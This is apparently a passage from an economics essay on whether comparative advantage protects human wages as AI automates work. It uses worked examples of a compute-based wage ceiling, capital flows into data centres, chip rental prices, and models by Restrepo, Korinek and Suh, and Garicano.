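Tabarrok applies Boudreaux's point about new capital to AI. Adding many AI workers without new equipment would lower wages, but it would also raise the return on equipment, so investors would supply more of it until wages recovered. Tabarrok concedes that capital may grow much more slowly than the number of AI workers, which could hold wages down for a long time. *AGI Scenarios*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, describes the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation, in which wages can fall even before machines can do everything.

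Another difficulty, besides speed, is that the new capital may not go to people. In a 2025 post on how little economic theory alone can establish about wages under full automation, the economist Philip Trammell includes a model in which capital can produce things either with people or alone.

Suppose there are 100 workers and 100 units of capital, and that the output of businesses with human workers is the square root of the product of their capital and workers. With all the capital in these businesses, they produce 100. An extra unit of capital or an extra worker would add 0.5 to output, so the return on capital and the wage are both 0.5. Data centres that need no workers then become available, and investors move capital into them until it earns the same return there as in the businesses with human workers.

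| | Total capital | Return on capital | Capital working with people | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data centres | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Data centres return 1 | 100 | 1 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Capital grows, data centres still return 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Capital grows, return falls to 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 400 | 1.00 |

In the second row, three-quarters of the capital moves from the workers to AI. Total output rises from 100 to 125, but the workers' income falls from 50 to 25 while the capital owners' income rises from 50 to 100. This is the result Daly described for capital that moves abroad, except that here the capital does not cross a border.

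Tabarrok's reply fails in the third row, where each extra data centre earns as much as the last, so all the new capital goes into data centres. It succeeds in the fourth row, where the return falls as investors build more. Capital then eventually flows back to businesses with human workers and can raise wages above their starting point. The more expensive chips and electricity that Krugman describes lower the return on further data centres, but they also raise costs for the businesses that employ people.

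Better tools and methods for human workers would also raise their wages. In this example, workers who became twice as productive would earn 0.50 again even if data centres kept returning 1. Tabarrok expects AI to bring many such improvements, much as tractors let farmers earn a living while food became cheap. One reader of Trammell's post was more pessimistic about wages, because capital might leave the uses that make people more productive.

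Another reader noticed that workers in such a model would do better if they could separate themselves from the automated economy. In the example, a law that kept all 100 units of capital in businesses with human workers would hold the wage at 0.50 but reduce output by 25 units. Daly wanted to restrict capital movements between countries for the same reason.

Some American states have begun to restrict data centres, mostly because of concerns about electricity, water and utility bills. New York suspended their construction in July 2026 and Texas followed in August. Smith, in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, favours some limits in the long run, to stop AI from outbidding people for natural resources, but warns that an abrupt ban would cut off the country's main source of growth. He adds that a ban in one state just sends the data centres to another, since AI works equally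 well from either.

Ricardo had raised this difficulty in his chapter on machinery. He thought a country should not discourage machines, because their owners would then take their capital abroad, which would hurt workers more than the machines did. Capital that stayed at home would still employ some people, though an $8.2 billion campus employs only about 100.

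## How far human wages could fall

An employer who can have AI do a job will not pay a person more than the AI would cost. This sets a wage ceiling for any work that AI can do. The ceiling depends on the rental price of compute, which is what it costs to use one unit for an hour, and on how much compute the work takes:

wage ceiling = rental price of compute × compute needed to match an hour of human work

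### The doctor's wage

In Smith's Noahpinion essay, one unit of compute does the work of five human doctors, so replacing one doctor takes a fifth of a unit. As long as engineering firms pay $2,000 an hour for a unit, that fifth costs $400 an hour. An hour of the doctor's work is worth only $200 to patients, so she keeps her job.

Now suppose investors can build more compute and rent it out at an illustrative $50 an hour. Replacing the doctor then costs $10, and no clinic will pay her more than that.

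| Rental price of compute | Cost of replacing an hour of the doctor's work | Doctor's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $600 | $120 | $120 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |

The doctor keeps her $200 wage only while compute rents for at least $1,000. Cheaper compute lowers the value of her comparative advantage, but she still has one in every row because she and the AI remain as good at medicine and engineering as they were before.

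She could leave medicine for work that takes AI more compute, and the cost of that compute would then limit her pay. Restrepo shows that in an economy where compute can do all valuable work, people do best in the job that would take the most compute to replicate, and they earn at most the value of that compute. Less essential work, perhaps crafts or hospitality, is left to people because it pays too little to be worth automating, so wages there are below this limit.

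Wages in this economy stay above zero but stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion people would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total computing power.

### Pay and the cost of upkeep

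The wage ceiling can fall below what a worker needs to live on. Suppose the doctor needs to earn $15 an hour to live. Compute must then rent for at least $75 an hour for her pay to be enough. If it rents for $50, no employer will offer her that much.

Ricardo's England could keep its cloth trade by cutting wages, unless its workers already earned just enough to live on. The doctor now faces the same limit. Her wage cannot fall far enough to compete, so the work goes to the producer with the lowest absolute cost, as Daly argued. She might still accept $10 if she had savings, a pension or shares in a data centre, but she could not live on that wage alone.

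Charles Dillon also points out that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to produce the most, but not what anyone will earn. He notes that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, although the principle applies to them as much as to anyone else.

### What the lower wage would buy

A fall in hourly pay from $200 to $10 is less severe than it sounds, because cheap compute also lowers prices. If AI provides an hour's worth of a human doctor's care for $10, the doctor's hourly pay still buys as much care as before. If AI can make everything else she buys using only compute, those prices fall too. Some may fall further than her pay, since AI is even better at engineering than at medicine.

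Trade theory gives the same result. Restrepo points out that when one country is much larger than the other, the larger one may make both goods and set their relative price. If Ricardo's Portugal were that large, cloth would sell for Portugal's opportunity cost of 1.125 units of wine, the best price England could get. People who trade with a vast stock of compute are in England's position.

Restrepo also proves that, under certain assumptions, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. If that were more than they add to the AI economy, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already uses workers where they add most, so they must add at least as much where they are, and their wages reflect what they add. Individual workers can still lose, because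 the proof covers only the total.

The proof also assumes that workers who separate from the AI economy can produce as before without taking any scarce resources with them. In the example based on Trammell's model, workers needed capital, and their wage halved when most of it moved to data centres. Restrepo acknowledges a similar problem with land and energy, since a zone without AI would have to bid against the AI economy for both. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both, and because the total of wages and income from land would still rise. That total could rise while wages fall, however, so workers who own no land could still be worse off.

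### Energy, land and the fate of horses

A human doctor can work without compute, but she needs food, heating and somewhere to live, which require energy and land that data centres also need. Smith concedes that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food.

Suppose energy is the only scarce resource, an AI uses 2 kilowatt-hours to do an hour of human work, and a person's upkeep takes 5 kilowatt-hours for each hour worked. At $1 per kilowatt-hour, the wage ceiling is $2 and upkeep costs $5. At $10, the ceiling is $20 and upkeep costs $50. Expensive energy raises the ceiling by making compute more expensive, but it raises the cost of upkeep in the same proportion, so the person cannot live on the wage at any energy price. If the AI needed 10 kilowatt-hours instead, a wage at the ceiling would cover upkeep at any energy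 price.

In this case, absolute advantage in using energy determines how far human wages fall. Jones likewise found that absolute costs matter in trade for resources that can move. Energy can move from people to machines, much as capital moves from England to Portugal in Daly's argument.

In practice, compute also needs chips and factories, which raise its price without making food or housing more expensive. Smith uses this to argue that people may keep a high standard of living. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and infers that something other than energy limits the supply of compute. But a newer factory produces far more computing capacity, so its higher cost does not show that a unit of compute is getting more expensive.

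Smith illustrates his own warning with horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers fell sharply after the motor car arrived. Their food had become cheaper, but city land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals had become too valuable to use on horses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, also uses horses to show that Ricardo's principle does not protect the weaker party. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that the principle never applied to horses, because they did not own themselves and could not refuse to trade. Ricardo's countries trade only if they want to, so neither can end up worse off than it would be alone.

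People can refuse to trade, but refusing helps only those who have enough land and energy to live without trading, and most workers have neither.

Smith gives two cases in which markets directed local resources to distant buyers. Farming businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. He expects most governments to step in before AI deprives their citizens of resources in the same way. AI's demand for energy is still modest on a world scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI uses tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state.

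### Will compute stay expensive?

Smith argues that even if compute becomes very cheap, "no amount of physical abundance" can make comparative advantage irrelevant. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising.

That is right about comparative advantage, but the doctor's wage depends on the rental price of compute. If investors can supply more compute at $50 an hour, they respond to higher demand by building more data centres, and the price returns to $50 unless chips or electricity become more expensive. Korinek and Suh (2024) describe the same process in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, compute earns very high returns, but investors build more until it earns no more than other equipment. The paper adds that this may take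 a long time.

Recent prices suggest that the supply of AI chips is taking a long time to catch up with demand. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Yet Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median advertised rent for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the oldest chips became cheaper to rent.

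There are also signs that the shortage may ease. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the price of renting Nvidia's B200 chip at short notice rose 28 per cent between May and November 2026, while the price of a two-year contract rose only 14 per cent. The smaller rise for long contracts may mean that customers expect rents to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late 2026.

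Even if chip rents stay high, the wage ceiling can fall because better software needs less compute to do the same work. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of using large AI models fell 39 per cent in a month when chip rents rose, though some of that fall may have come from customers switching to cheaper models. Customers used 79 per cent more AI but spent only 8 per cent more on it. Smith is right that demand grows as AI becomes cheaper, but an employer choosing between a person and an AI compares what each would cost for the same work, and the AI's cost can fall while chip rents rise.

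Chip rents give a rough idea of where the ceiling on wages might be. In October 2026, the H100, an older Nvidia chip, rented for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Matching a worker would therefore cost $2.74 an hour in chip rent if it took one H100 running full time, or about $22 if it took eight. An employer would also have to pay for the AI model and for someone to check its work, and there are many jobs AI still can't do.

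The physical limit on chips that Econlib cites may not keep compute expensive either. Its 140-fold figure comes from dividing the 48-nanometre spacing of today's transistor gates by the 0.34-nanometre width of a carbon atom. But the number of transistors that fit on a flat chip depends on area, so this ratio of lengths should be squared, which gives almost 20,000.

Even a 140-fold improvement could ruin the doctor. If the rental price fell in proportion, from $2,000 to about $14, her wage ceiling would be less than $3. Econlib also reports that the cost of running an AI system as capable as OpenAI's early model GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Transistors shrank far less over those two years, so a limit on their size would not have prevented most of that fall.

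### When there is more compute than work

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) examines what happens if there is more compute than there are problems worth giving it. Some compute sits idle, and the rental price of compute falls to zero. If AI can work without human help, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, while people who know more still handle the problems it cannot solve. Most income goes to whoever owns the problems, meaning the opportunities to do paid work.

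But if every job still needs a person, perhaps to take responsibility or to do something physical, human time is the scarce resource and all income goes to workers. Garicano gives the example of radiologists. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them, but by 2025 demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs. AI systems could read scans well, but hospitals still needed a person in charge of each case.

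Garicano also argues that entrepreneurs can prevent a glut by finding more work for AI. Someone has to turn a vague need into a task with the right data and a way to check the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1 and the AI solves 80 per cent of those it tries, so each attempt is worth 80 cents on average. If preparing a problem costs 30 cents, entrepreneurs keep preparing them until no compute is idle, and compute then rents for 50 cents per attempt. If preparation costs 80 cents or more, they stop and the rental price stays at zero.

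Garicano concludes that wages stay positive as long as preparing a problem costs less than the AI's attempt is worth. But if preparation costs 79 cents, compute rents for only one cent, and a wage based on that price may be far below what a worker needs to live on. A complete glut of chips should be temporary, because nobody would keep building chips to rent them for nothing. Once enough of the existing chips wore out, the rental price would have to cover the cost of new ones.

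### Work that complements AI

Hendrickson (2026) argues in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* that price changes will always leave people some work. An employer should use a person for a task when the wage divided by the person's productivity is lower than the price of compute divided by the AI's productivity. This condition is another way of stating the wage ceiling. As AI improves, demand for compute rises and demand for labour falls, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are the cheaper choice for some tasks.

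In this argument, people keep their jobs because their relative pay falls. Hendrickson admits that comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everyone lives at subsistence. More hopefully, he argues that the number of tasks can grow. A richer society invents new goods, and cheap labour gives firms a reason to find new ways to use it. Some of this work may complement AI, meaning that more AI makes it more valuable.

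In Korinek and Suh's model, complementarity between tasks protects wages only for a time. Production needs many different tasks, and machines can do more of them each year. At first this raises wages, because output depends increasingly on the tasks that only people can do. But the people whom machines replace move into those remaining tasks. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need, so some have to do the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labour then earns no more than a unit of capital.

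In one example, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks and then fall by about 85 per cent. Wages fall even though the tasks strongly complement one another, because a person and a machine that can do the same task are substitutes.

Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages change over time. If machines take 20 years to become able to do everything, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines take five years, wages collapse after about three. On their starting figures, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.40 at the outset to 0.50 after the collapse, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. These units do not correspond to a standard of living, so we cannot tell from them whether 0.50 would cover a worker's upkeep.

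Wages can recover if machines remain unable to do some tasks. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but investors then build enough capital to make human labour scarce again, and wages start rising after about nine years. Wages can also rise if AI speeds up research, making both people and machines more productive.

A fixed supply of land or minerals makes the outlook for wages worse, because investors eventually run out of worthwhile places to add capital. When such a resource accounts for 10 per cent of production, wages peak after about ten years and eventually settle at 0.14, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do.

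How suddenly wages fall depends partly on what limits AI. In Restrepo's model, if compute is scarce, employers automate a job only once wages have reached the cost of the compute, so pay changes gradually. If compute is plentiful and AI is limited by its software, wages can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task a group of workers could do.

The wage ceiling does not apply where people insist on having a human do the job. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of them, wages could keep growing even after AI could do everything. But they doubt that all such jobs would last, since people may find it hard to defend keeping human judges if AI judges are much fairer.

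A government could also slow automation to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, it would not need to start until about year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had.
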